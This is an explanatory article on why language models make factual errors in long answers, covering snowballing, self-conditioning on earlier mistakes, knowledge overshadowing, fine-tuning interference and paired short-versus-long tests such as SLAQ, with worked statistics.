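If nine of the 100 tokens are key, each has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the others are almost never wrong, the chance of an error-free text rises to 91%. But most of that gain comes from assuming fewer errors in total. If the text still averaged one error, as in the original example, and errors occurred only in the nine key tokens, each of those tokens would have an 11% chance of being wrong, and the text would be error-free only 35% of the time.

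The optimism therefore depends on key tokens becoming rarer as a text gets longer. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on one benchmark. The hypothesis is plausible for an argument that keeps returning to the same few points. But they count factual claims among the key tokens, which makes it less plausible for a biography, where each new sentence may add another name or date.

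They also expect errors to cluster, because the text after a wrong key token tends to fit the mistake. In a related mathematical analysis, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) concludes that accumulated error stays below a limit when tokens depend mainly on their neighbours, but can't fall below a certain level when they depend on tokens far away. A biography whose dates must agree with each other looks more like the second case.

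### Snowballing after a hasty answer

When researchers asked GPT-4 in 2023 whether 9677 was prime, it answered that it was not, because 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is 9685, and 9677 is prime. When asked separately, GPT-4 appeared able to identify that 13 was not a factor. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named this behaviour snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. A model snowballs when it states a falsehood to fit an earlier error, though it rejects that falsehood when asked about it alone.

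The researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. In the first, they asked whether a number was prime, and it always was. In the second, they asked whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. In the third, they listed 12 flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible. Wrong answers to these questions tend to include a claim that is easy to check, such as a false factor, a particular senator or a flight that doesn't exist.

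ChatGPT answered only 40% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 only 17%. Zhang and colleagues then asked each model, in a new session, about the false claims in its explanations. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%. These figures may somewhat overstate how well the models recognise their errors, because every explanation they checked contained a false claim, and a model inclined to answer "no" would do well.

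The models usually committed to an answer in their first word. ChatGPT began with "yes" or "no" 98% of the time and GPT-4 96% of the time. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, and testing a large number for factors takes many steps, so the first word was often little better than a guess. The model had not yet written anything when it made this first error, so exposure bias can explain only the false multiplication that followed.

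When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the models made no errors on the senator questions and got at most 10% of the prime questions and 30% of the flight questions wrong. This supports the idea that committing to an answer too early caused many of the errors. However, about 95% of the answers GPT-4 still got wrong contained a snowballed claim, so writing the reasoning first didn't stop one mistake from leading to another.

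These tasks mostly test reasoning and bear only indirectly on stored facts. The prompt lists the flights, and a model is unlikely to have memorised the factors of thousands of numbers. The senator questions come closest to testing recall. GPT-4 wrote that John P. Hale had attended the University of Pennsylvania, but named Bowdoin when asked directly. A tester who read only the longer answer might have concluded that the model had not learned where Hale studied.

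Both models are now old. Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing in open-ended writing too. Later researchers have studied such writing by looking for streaks of correct and incorrect facts, and by altering first sentences to see what follows.

### Planted errors in earlier turns

After GPT-4 wrongly claimed that 9677 was not prime, it could only defend the claim with a false factor. Earlier errors might also make later answers worse when those answers don't have to be consistent with them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs almost no knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds correctly to its previous total,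 even if that total was wrong, so one error doesn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

Accuracy still fell as the conversation went on. Either the growing length of the prefix or the errors in it could have caused the drop. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was below its starting level, so length alone caused some of the drop. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

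Larger models lost less accuracy as the number of turns grew. Those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but planted errors still reduced their accuracy. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern the text contains, including a pattern of wrong answers. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) reports a similar relation between size and snowballing in long factual answers.

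"Thinking" versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models had about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to solve the task rather than continue the pattern. They may also have been less exposed to the pattern, because their thinking didn't refer back to earlier answers. Self-conditioning also weakened in the other models when the researchers removed the earlier turns, which supports the second explanation. Ordinary step-by-step prompting wasn't enough to prevent self-conditioning.

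A model can safely ignore its earlier answers when each turn requires only one addition to the current total. If it ignored what it had already written in a biography, it might contradict or repeat itself, so these results don't show that thinking would protect it there. The task also supplies every number in the prompt, so it can't show what happens to stored facts.

A later experiment on newer models gives less reason to expect thinking to help. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into earlier turns as if the model had given them, then asked the same question again. On 43 problems about shapes, this lowered accuracy by an average of 37% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models did worse, including Gemini, which could use up to 2,048 tokens of thinking.

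In tests of three small open models, accuracy fell by 10–42% after one planted mistake and by 24–62% after five. Copying explains much of this drop. On a set of graduate-level science questions, 90% of the wrong answers that Gemma 2 9B gave after five planted mistakes repeated the planted option. Models have less opportunity to copy in Sinha and colleagues' task, because each turn has a new sum. This could explain why thinking helped there, but so could Gemini's limited thinking budget.

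Planted errors may affect a model differently from its own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained models to detect and correct artificial mistakes in their reasoning, but the skill carried over poorly to mistakes the models made themselves. Even when a model detected its own error, it often repeated it. Nam and colleagues suspect that a model's own errors do more harm than planted ones, which would mean their figures understate the effect in ordinary use. Stronger models have also appeared since their tests, so the size of the effect in the leading systems of late 2026 remains uncertain.

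### How exposure bias gets into short tests

A test avoids exposure bias completely only if the model gives a one-token answer to a single question in a new session, without reasoning first. Most short-form tests fail to meet at least one of these conditions, and each unmet condition needs its own check.

Most names and dates take several tokens. One of the models in section 2 once answered the *Hilary and Jackie* question with Neville Marriner instead of the correct conductor, Daniel Barenboim. After the model wrote "Neville", "Marriner" was almost inevitable. A tester can supply the start of the correct answer, "Daniel", and see whether the model completes it. If it does, the first name may have been the obstacle.

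But the first name is also a hint, so the tester should try it after an unrelated question about a conductor. If "Barenboim" follows there too, the model may be naming the most famous conductor called Daniel. An easier precaution is to ask for less, such as a year instead of a full date, and to report accuracy separately for answers of different lengths. Longer answers may also be about harder facts, so a lower score for them doesn't prove exposure bias.

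Example answers in a prompt have a similar effect. They occupy the same place in the prefix as the model's own earlier answers, though they aren't strictly a case of exposure bias because the tester wrote them. Simhi and colleagues showed with their planted question-and-answer pairs that wrong examples cause errors.

Correct examples can also influence the answer. Nam and colleagues showed models an unusual but correct solution to each of five programming problems. When this solution appeared as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often stopped producing alternatives. On one problem, the number of different solutions it produced in 50 attempts fell from 13 to one. A tester should therefore verify every example answer and run the test with several sets of examples and with none. If the model gets a fact right with only one set, it may have followed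 a pattern in those examples without knowing the fact.

Earlier turns are the easiest problem to fix, because the tester can start a fresh session for every question. A fresh session matters most when the tester repeats a question to see how consistent the answers are. On 50 of the graduate-level science questions, the entropy of Gemma 2 9B's answers was 0.86 bits, out of a maximum of two for four options. After ten earlier turns with the same planted answer, the entropy fell to zero, so the model gave the same answer every time. A tester who drew all the samples from one conversation could mistake this repetition for confident knowledge.

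If the tester repeats questions that the model declined and this time requires an answer, the second pass should also begin in a new session. Otherwise, the earlier refusal will be part of the prefix. Putting several questions in one prompt creates the same problem as asking them over several turns, since the model's answer to one becomes part of the prefix for the next. To check existing results, the tester can repeat a random sample of the questions in fresh sessions and compare the answers one by one.

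Reasoning before the answer is harder to deal with because it often improves the score. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models on two sets of short factual questions, with reasoning switched on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and counted how many questions each model answered correctly at least once. Reasoning raised this number for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Most of the questions asked for a single fact and had no intermediate steps to work out.

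Part of the benefit came from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, accuracy on a corrected subset of SimpleQA was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The content of real reasoning helped more, because the model often recalled related facts that led it to the answer. When the researchers switched reasoning off and put a short list of those facts in the prompt, they recovered most of the gain.

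The same process can introduce errors. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in the reasoning, and found that wrong final answers were substantially more likely when the reasoning contained invented facts. An obscure question could lead to both, so this alone doesn't show that the invented facts caused the wrong answers. However, favouring attempts whose facts had passed the check raised accuracy. Those attempts were compared with others at the same question, so the question's difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

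Jia and Mu (2026) tested the causal link more directly in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took Gemma 2 9B's step-by-step reasoning on questions it had answered correctly, made one step wrong, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The table shows how often the model followed the error to a wrong answer.

| Questions | Accuracy without planted errors | Followed the planted error |
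|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On MMLU, the rate at which the model followed planted errors varied from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for "global facts". The errors planted in the school mathematics were wrong numbers or operations, while those in the other sets were mostly false statements. This difference doesn't explain the pattern, because the model followed wrong numbers 64.5% of the time when Jia and Mu put them into harder arithmetic problems. The figure for BIG-Bench Hard may be too high. A simple rule labelled one group of answers as following the planted step, but human readers judged that the model had ignored the step in 40% of them. A model trained specifically for reasoning followed errors less often.

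These results may explain why the older studies of recovery disagreed. Models seem to recover well when a task is easy for them and badly when it is hard. If so, a model's own earlier text affects its answers most on facts near the knowledge boundary, which are the facts a tester most wants to classify. The pattern may not apply to errors in earlier turns, because Nam and colleagues found only a weak relation between how well a model first answered a question and how well it resisted planted answers.

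Reasoning can change what the test measures even when every step is correct. Calderon and colleagues describe a model that can't directly recall where Oasis played its first show. It might recall that the band came from Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there, and that new bands played at the Boardwalk. It could then infer the right answer without having stored it as a fact about Oasis.

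The basic check is to run the same model on the same questions with reasoning on and off, and to report both scores. The score without reasoning is the better measure of direct recall, while the score with reasoning shows what the model can answer with the help of its own text. When reasoning changes an answer from wrong to right, the tester can read the reasoning to see whether the model recalled the answer or worked it out. When reasoning changes an answer from right to wrong, the tester can look for an invented fact and ask the model about it in a new session. Some models don't allow users to turn reasoning off or read it in full, so testers can't use their short answers to separate recall from the effects of hidden reasoning.

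## How facts interfere with one another

Multi-fact interference can cause a model to get a date wrong in a biography of Einstein even when the text before it is correct. Facts can interfere with one another while the model is learning them, when a question resembles a more familiar one, and when the answer already contains related facts. Short answers prevent only the last of these.

### Frequent facts that displace rare ones

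*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen-Chat, when asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning, named Yoshua Bengio, who works in the field but is Canadian. The researchers call this knowledge overshadowing, which happens when a fact that is common in the training text displaces a rarer one that shares its wording.

They describe it with two facts whose prompts have some words in common:

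shared words + *a* → A (frequent)

shared words + *b* → B (rare)

In one example, the shared word is "Happy". The common phrase "Happy New" leads to "Year", while the rarer "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". A model that reads "Happy Groundhog" and writes "Year" has responded as if the distinguishing word were missing. The researchers measure this with a relative rate:

R = (share of rare prompts that get answer A) ÷ (share of frequent prompts that get answer A)

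If a model answers A on 40% of the rare prompts and 80% of the frequent ones, R is 40/80, or 50%. Dividing by the rate on frequent prompts adjusts for a model that hasn't fully learned the frequent fact and so is less likely to confuse the rare one with it.

The law relates R to three quantities. P is the number of training examples of the frequent fact divided by the number of examples of the rare one. L is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of its distinguishing part. For "A famous singer in North Korea is", which a model completed with Kim Jong Un, the researchers count seven tokens. Only "singer" is distinguishing, so L is 7. S is the number of parameters in the model. For P, the law is

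R = α log(P/P₀)

where α and P₀ are constants estimated from experiments. It has the same form for L and S, with other constants. Every tenfold increase in P therefore adds the same number of percentage points to R.

Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens so that they could control the frequencies exactly. The models had between 160 million and 13 billion parameters, and P ranged from 2 to 100. R rose roughly with the logarithm of each quantity. The researchers then fine-tuned models on invented facts in ordinary language and used the earlier results to predict R. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual value, equivalent to predicting 54% when the true figure was 50%. The researchers changed one quantity at a time, so the law doesn't describe how the three combine.

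In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that hallucination becomes more common as P rises and as the shared wording gets longer relative to the distinguishing words. To measure the effect of P, they fine-tuned models on invented facts and asked them when or where an event happened, or who was *not* a member of some profession. The table shows the relative rate for their largest and smallest types of model.

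| Model and question | P = 10 | P = 25 | P = 50 | P = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, when | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Pythia 410M, when | 16.5% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, where | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Pythia 410M, where | 30.4% | 33.6% | 42.6% | 60.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, who was not | 72.7% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |

The first row allows a rough check of the law. A straight line in log P from 45.7% to 70.5% would pass through 55.6% at P = 25 and 63.0% at P = 50, four or five points above the measured rates. That is a fair approximation, but the law must fail at large enough P, because the line keeps rising while R has an upper limit. Llama 2 had already reached 100% on random tokens at P = 100.

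Larger models generally had higher rates in both studies, possibly because they generalise more readily from the frequent pattern. But all the models learned these facts from small artificial datasets. Large models trained on ordinary text recall more facts overall, so this result doesn't mean they will do worse on a short test.

Some wrong answers may reflect how common an answer is in the training data, rather than one fact displacing another. In one sample of the training data for the "where" questions, five different events happened in Dubai and one in Istanbul. A model that answers "Dubai" for the Istanbul event may have learned only that Dubai is the usual answer to questions of this type.

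The better evidence that models had stored the rare facts comes from a way of recovering them. Zhang and colleagues ran each prompt twice, once in full and once without the distinguishing words, and scored the possible next tokens by the difference:

score = log P(token | full prompt) − log P(token | prompt without *b*)

Suppose that "Year" has a probability of 0.6 after "Happy Groundhog" and 0.8 after "Happy" alone, while "Day" has a probability of 0.2 after "Happy Groundhog" and 0.01 after "Happy" alone. Greedy decoding picks "Year". The subtraction gives "Year" a score of −0.3 and "Day" a score of 3.0, because "Groundhog" made "Day" twenty times as likely. On the random-token prompts, this method raised accuracy from 20.8% to 46.8% for Llama 2 and from 21.6% to 49.5% for Mistral, another open model. The method does not change the models' parameters, so the models must have stored many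 of the facts they got wrong under greedy decoding. A tester using ordinary short prompts would have placed those facts outside the knowledge boundary.

There is less evidence from outside artificial datasets because few developers publish their training text. The 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues used OLMo, an open model whose training text is public. When asked for outstanding male nurses, OLMo gave a list that included footballers and a woman. The training text mentioned the more common combination 112,177 times and the rarer one 5,124 times. When asked for female AI scientists, OLMo included Bengio and Yann LeCun, both men. The counts were 431 for men and zero for women, which looks more like missing knowledge than displaced knowledge. But OLMo also named Fei-Fei Li, a woman, so the count probably missed other ways of stating the same fact.

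Fame alone doesn't make a wrong candidate a strong rival to the right one. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes questions about scientists that have a right and a wrong candidate, with fame estimated from Wikipedia page views, page length and links. Models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, the opposite of what a simple preference for famous names would produce. One GPT setting had an error rate of 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others, and the difference went the same way in every other setting. The study suggests that the errors come from a link between a person and a particular award, institution or field. For example, Bengio is a strong rival in a question about machine learning, but probably not in one about chemistry.

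Limiting the length of the answer does not prevent overshadowing, since the model can go wrong in its first word. Qwen-Chat made its mistake in reply to one short question. The wording of the question matters more. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o in one sentence about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, it gave the cat a 0% chance of being alive. When they added a longer description of the box's contents but still used the word "dead" only once, it answered 50%, the familiar answer for a live cat. This is a single example, but it fits the law's prediction for L and suggests keeping the question short and making its distinguishing words prominent.

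### Short questions that need two facts

The question "In what year was the author of *1984* born?" has a single answer, but to reach it the model must link the book to George Orwell and Orwell to 1903. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such questions in cases where the model could answer both parts separately. They wanted to predict which combined questions the model would get wrong without asking it those questions.

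The network represents each part of the question as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a direction in space. It can read one direction without picking up another if the two are at right angles, but directions that are close together add noise to each other. The researchers measured overlap as the absolute value of the cosine of the angle, which is 0 for right angles and 1 for parallel directions. When they grouped the questions by overlap, the correlation between overlap and accuracy was −0.855 for Llama-3.2-3B. Two other models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern.

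They also predicted failures on facts that a model knew in English but had to recall in another language. They measured the overlap between the English fact and directions common in text in the other language. The overlap predicted errors better than a simple baseline in every language and model they tested, except Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. These are correlations, so something else about a question could affect both the overlap and the error rate.

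A wrong answer to a combined question therefore doesn't show that the model lacks either fact. A tester can remove this problem by asking about the author and the birth year separately, in the model's strongest language.

### New facts that damage old ones

Interference can also change the stored facts. Developers usually fine-tune a model after its first stage of training, and this can make it give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) sorted facts with the labels that Gekhman and colleagues introduced in 2024. They fine-tuned models on 8,000 facts labelled HighlyKnown and 8,000 labelled Unknown, then tested them on HighlyKnown facts left out of the fine-tuning.

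In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the researchers' main example, accuracy on the left-out facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the researchers trained only on known facts, accuracy on the left-out facts stayed high and ended at 95.8%. The drop was therefore caused by learning new facts rather than by practice at answering questions.

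That leaves several possible explanations. Training on unknown facts might teach the model to answer even when it doesn't know the answer. New facts might displace old ones because the model has limited space. Or a new fact might disturb only the old facts that the network represents in a similar way. To distinguish between them, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model that invented places belonged to real countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had arbitrary labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

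The model learned all the new facts in both conditions. With a million facts about city-like names, its accuracy on the left-out facts fell 39 points from its peak, but with arbitrary labels it never fell more than four points, even at a million facts. If the model were simply running out of space or learning to answer whether or not it knew the answer, both kinds of name should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts.

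The researchers then made mixed names by replacing one or two tokens of a city-like name with pieces of an arbitrary label. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the network's internal representation of each kind of name was to its representations of real cities. The table shows the results for 10,000 new facts.

| Kind of invented name | Similarity to real cities | Drop on old facts |
|---|---|---|
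| Arbitrary label | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The steady rise is good evidence that overlap matters, since a simple distinction between names and codes wouldn't predict the two middle rows. Kaplan and colleagues explain it with a model of memory in which each place has a direction and each country has a score for that place. When training links Bergadena to Greece, it also changes the score for Greece at Milan:

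change at Milan ≈ (size of the push towards Greece) × (overlap between Bergadena and Milan)

An arbitrary label gets just as strong a push, but little of it reaches Milan because the two overlap only slightly. One new fact is unlikely to matter. Pushes towards different countries partly cancel out, but their combined effect still typically grows with the number of new facts. The model places Milan in another country once that country's score overtakes Italy's, which happens sooner if Italy's lead was small. The researchers present this account as a way to predict which facts suffer more, but it does not give the exact size of the loss.

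A short question can detect this damage but can't undo it, because the damage is in the parameters. A wrong answer also doesn't show whether the old fact is gone. Kaplan and colleagues note that some errors may come from weaker recall of facts the model still stores, in which case another prompt might retrieve them.

Fine-tuning a model to give short answers before testing it could therefore move the boundary between what it knows and what it doesn't. Training only on facts that the model already answers reliably avoids most of the problem. When the model also had to learn new facts, the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the answers of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced the 15-point drop to about two points, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. The damage was smaller in more ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 general instructions, where accuracy on known facts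 fell from its peak by 7.4 points without the penalty and 1.7 points with it. The researchers tested models with at most eight billion parameters, so the size of the effect in the largest systems is unknown.

### Lists with several correct answers

A model asked for three Chinese cities has to choose among many correct answers without repeating itself. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) traces how Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B do this when listing cities in a country, songs by an artist and films with an actor.

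Both models are stacks of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to the current position, and the feed-forward part then transforms the information at that position. Suppose a model is listing Chinese cities and has already written "Beijing". In the middle layers, attention copies information about China to the position where the next answer will begin. The feed-forward parts then raise the scores of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou together, although Beijing is already on the list. From about layer 28 of 32, attention picks up "Beijing" from the text and lowers its score, and the feed-forward parts strengthen this effect. The final layers raise the scores of the remaining answers, and Shanghai ends up with the highest score. The model repeats this process for the third city, suppressing both earlier answers.

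To check that earlier answers help the model avoid repeating them, Yan and Jia blocked attention from the final position to those answers and compared the feed-forward output with and without the block. With attention intact, old answers scored lower, as expected. New answers scored higher, so having "Beijing" in the list also helps the model recall "Shanghai". A list therefore doesn't have to become less accurate as it grows.

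They analysed only lists in which all three answers were correct. These made up about 70% of the lists for cities but only 10–15% of those for songs and films, partly because of strict matching and outdated answer keys. The mechanism therefore describes how successful recall works. Their experiments don't test whether a wrong fourth city results from a fault in promotion or suppression.

A short question about one fact in a new session gives the model no earlier answers to suppress, so this kind of interference disappears. The model can still promote several candidates if the wording fits more than one. Every item in these lists answers the same question about the same subject, so we can't determine from this mechanism how accurate a model is when one prompt asks for five different facts.

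### False statements that compete with memory

The prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" begins with a statement that contradicts what most models have learned. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models more than 47,000 prompts of this form, and also tested facts about sports, books, companies and languages.

On average, the models gave the memorised capital about 30% of the time. Larger models relied on memory more, and so did many models when the country was commonly mentioned. But for Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study, the country's frequency made almost no difference. The researchers also asked the questions without the false statement, which was essential for telling whether a model had a memory for the prompt to override. Small models almost never gave the right author of a book when the prompt named a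 wrong one, but many of them couldn't name the right author without the false statement either.

The prompt's wording affected answers more than any stable preference for memory or context did. Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital 0% of the time after the standard question and 95% of the time when the prompt instead continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Adding a fluent passage of about 120 tokens in support of the false claim made all 31 models follow the claim more often, by a median of 19 points. In the Pythia models, stating the false claim twice raised the share of answers that followed it to between 85% and 97%. An unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the statement and the question raised that share from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model but lowered it by up to 39 points in models from other families.

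*Task Matters* (2025) reports that passages containing false statements lowered accuracy even when the task called for memory alone, although less plausible passages did less harm.

A false sentence that the model wrote itself may have the same effect. This is an inference, because Fouilhé and colleagues planted all the false statements. It is a reasonable one because a model computes each token from the whole prefix, and their prompts didn't show who had written the false sentence. A biography that repeats or builds on a wrong date also resembles their fluent passages and repeated statements. The model's own errors are usually more plausible than London as the capital of Poland, so they might interfere with recall more strongly.

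Chat systems mark the model's turns, so training could teach a model to treat its own claims differently from a user's. A model is also more likely to make errors about facts it recalls weakly. If it gives the same wrong year twice in a biography, the first statement may have caused the second, or weak recall may have caused both. Asking a short question about the year in a new session removes the earlier statement, so a correct answer there would favour the first explanation.

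### A test for rival answers

Overshadowing remains even when answers are short, but a tester can estimate how much it lowers the score. The tester first collects rare facts, each paired with a more common rival that has similar wording. For example, the Volvo B58 is a bus, and the better-known BMW B58 is an engine. The rival should be chosen because it fits the same kind of question, since general fame is a poor guide. The tester should also ask about the rival and drop the pair if the model gets that question wrong.

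The second step is to find a control question for each rare fact, about something equally rare that has no such rival, such as a bus whose name no other product shares. The control is needed because rarity causes errors even without a rival. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several studies which found that models invent more about concepts that are rarer in their training data. Most testers can't count how often the training text mentions a subject, but they can match questions on Wikipedia page views or on counts from a public collection of text.

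The tester then asks each question in a new session and sorts the responses. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of conflicts between memory and prompts in computer code, sorts responses into those that match the model's memory, those that match the prompt and everything else. Here the useful categories are the correct answer, the rival's answer, other wrong answers and refusals. The tester should also look for the rival's answer in the control group, because if the model answers "BMW" for the bus with the unique name, BMW may be its usual guess for vehicles.

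Suppose that a tester has 100 rare facts with rivals and 100 controls, and gets these invented results.

| Answer | Facts with a rival | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 55 |
| The rival's answer | 35 | 8 |
| Another wrong answer | 20 | 30 |
| Declined | 5 | 7 |

The model gave the rival's answer 35 times, but judging by the controls, it would probably have given about eight of those answers anyway. The rivals therefore account for about 27. About 15 of these replaced correct answers, since the model got 15 fewer right than in the control group, and the other 12 replaced different wrong answers or refusals. In this example, interference lowered the measured knowledge by about 15 points, and a tester who blamed the rivals for all 35 errors would have overestimated the effect by more than a factor of two.

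*Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) defines an absolute overshadowing rate as the share of rare prompts that get the frequent answer, which is 35% here. If the model answered 95% of the questions about the rivals correctly, the relative rate R would be 0.35 ÷ 0.95, or about 37%. Both rates are useful for comparing models, but neither subtracts the eight answers the model would probably have given without a rival.

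With 100 questions in each group, the margin of error on the 27-point difference is about 11 points either way, so the rivals clearly had an effect. The margin on the 15-point loss is about 14 points, so the true loss could be close to zero or nearly 30. Four times as many questions would halve both margins. The estimated loss also depends on how well the groups match, since slightly easier controls would produce an apparent loss even without interference.

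The tester can check whether the model had stored the facts it missed by asking those questions again with more specific wording, such as "the B58 bus chassis" instead of "the B58". The extra words could also hint at the answer, so the control questions need similar additions. If the longer wording corrects 12 of the 35 rival answers but only two of the 38 wrong answers in the control group, it probably helped by distinguishing the bus from the engine, in which case the model had already stored those 12 facts.

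## Asking for the same facts alone and in one long answer

If a model writes a biography of Einstein with the wrong birth year, it may never have stored the year, or the rest of the biography may have interfered with its recall. A paired test helps distinguish between these explanations. The tester asks about each fact in a set alone in a new session, then asks for all of them in one long answer, and grades both sets of answers against the same references.

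Choosing the facts beforehand matters because a model that writes freely selects which facts to mention. It could easily score higher on a biography that leaves out every doubtful date than on short questions that ask for those dates. This is a selection effect, a difference in score that arises because the long answer and the short questions cover different facts. A paired test largely removes this effect, so it comes closer to measuring the context effect, which is the difference in accuracy on the same fact when the model states it in a long answer rather than alone. However, a paired test can't show which facts the model would have included if it had written freely.

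### How SLAQ pairs its questions

The main test of this kind is SLAQ (Short-Long Form Alignment for Factual Question Answering), which Obaid ul Islam and colleagues published in October 2025. They revised the paper in January 2026, and the revision is the better source for exact figures.

SLAQ has 600 topics with five facts each. For the Punic Wars, the short questions ask when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted altogether, which two powers fought, who the famous Carthaginian general was, and what Hannibal crossed Italy with. The long query asks the model to discuss the Punic Wars, covering the same five points in the same order.

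Half of the topics come from heavily viewed Wikipedia pages and half from rarely viewed ones. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the questions from the articles for less than $20. The researchers checked all 3,600 short and long questions by hand and found faults in 77. About two thirds of the short questions ask for something other than a named entity, such as a definition or a property. These are harder to grade than a question about a date, because a question like "What is literary criticism?" has many acceptable answers.

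The researchers tested 16 open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using greedy decoding. They asked for one sentence in reply to each short question and a clear, concise answer to each long one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, graded the answers as right or wrong. If a long answer left out one of the five facts, that fact counted as wrong.

### Four scores from one table

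Every fact in a paired test gets two grades, one when asked alone and one in the long answer, so it belongs in one of four cells. The table gives invented results for 1,000 facts.

| | Right in the long answer | Wrong in the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 300 | 130 |
| Wrong alone | 90 | 480 |

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues compute four scores from counts like these:

Short accuracy = (300 + 130) ÷ 1,000 = 43%

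Long accuracy = (300 + 90) ÷ 1,000 = 39%

Alignment = (300 + 480) ÷ 1,000 = 78%

Signed alignment = (300 − 480) ÷ 1,000 = −0.18

Alignment is the share of facts with the same grade in both formats, even if the answers differ. If a model dates the First Punic War to 264–243 BCE in one format and to 264–241 AD in the other, that fact counts as aligned because both answers are wrong. Signed alignment is the share of facts the model gets right in both formats minus the share it gets wrong in both. Its sign shows whether more of the agreement comes from right answers or wrong ones.

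The accuracy scores differ by only four points, but 220 facts got different grades in the two formats. The model got 130 facts right only when asked for them alone, and 90 only in the long answer. Counting a fact as known if the model gets it right in either format gives 520 known facts, while requiring both gives 300.

With these four cells, signed alignment depends only on the two accuracies. It always equals short accuracy plus long accuracy minus one, which here is 0.43 + 0.39 − 1 = −0.18. A negative score means only that the average of the two accuracies is below 50%. Harder questions would lower the score even if the model were just as consistent.

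Raw alignment also depends on how difficult the facts are, because unrelated grades often agree by chance. Chance agreement is 62.5% for a model that gets a quarter of the facts right in each format and 50% for one that gets half right. If both models have an alignment of 75%, the weaker model's alignment is a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and the stronger model's is halfway.

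### Testing the difference

A drop from 43% to 39% could be luck. The 780 facts with matching grades don't favour either format, so the usual paired test, called McNemar's test, uses only the other 220. If the formats were equally good, about 110 of those facts would fall in each cell. The test statistic is

(130 − 90)² ÷ (130 + 90) = 7.3

If neither format had an advantage, a value this large would occur about 0.7% of the time. The four-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 2.9 points, so the long answer seems to do some harm.

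That calculation treats the 1,000 facts as independent, but they are not if they come from 200 topics with five facts each, because all five facts in a topic share one long answer. If the model confuses the Punic Wars with another conflict or stops writing early, it can miss several facts at once. The 200 long answers therefore give the tester less information than 1,000 separate ones would.

The usual correction multiplies the variance by

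1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of facts per topic and ρ is the correlation, within a topic, between the differences in grade. With five facts and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 2.2 times as large. The margin of error rises from 2.9 to 4.3 points, and the four-point difference could be zero. An easy way to avoid having to estimate the correlation is to compute the difference for each topic and then analyse the 200 topic differences. The tester can also draw whole topics at random, with replacement, thousands of times and see how much the result varies.

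### Small losses and steady agreement

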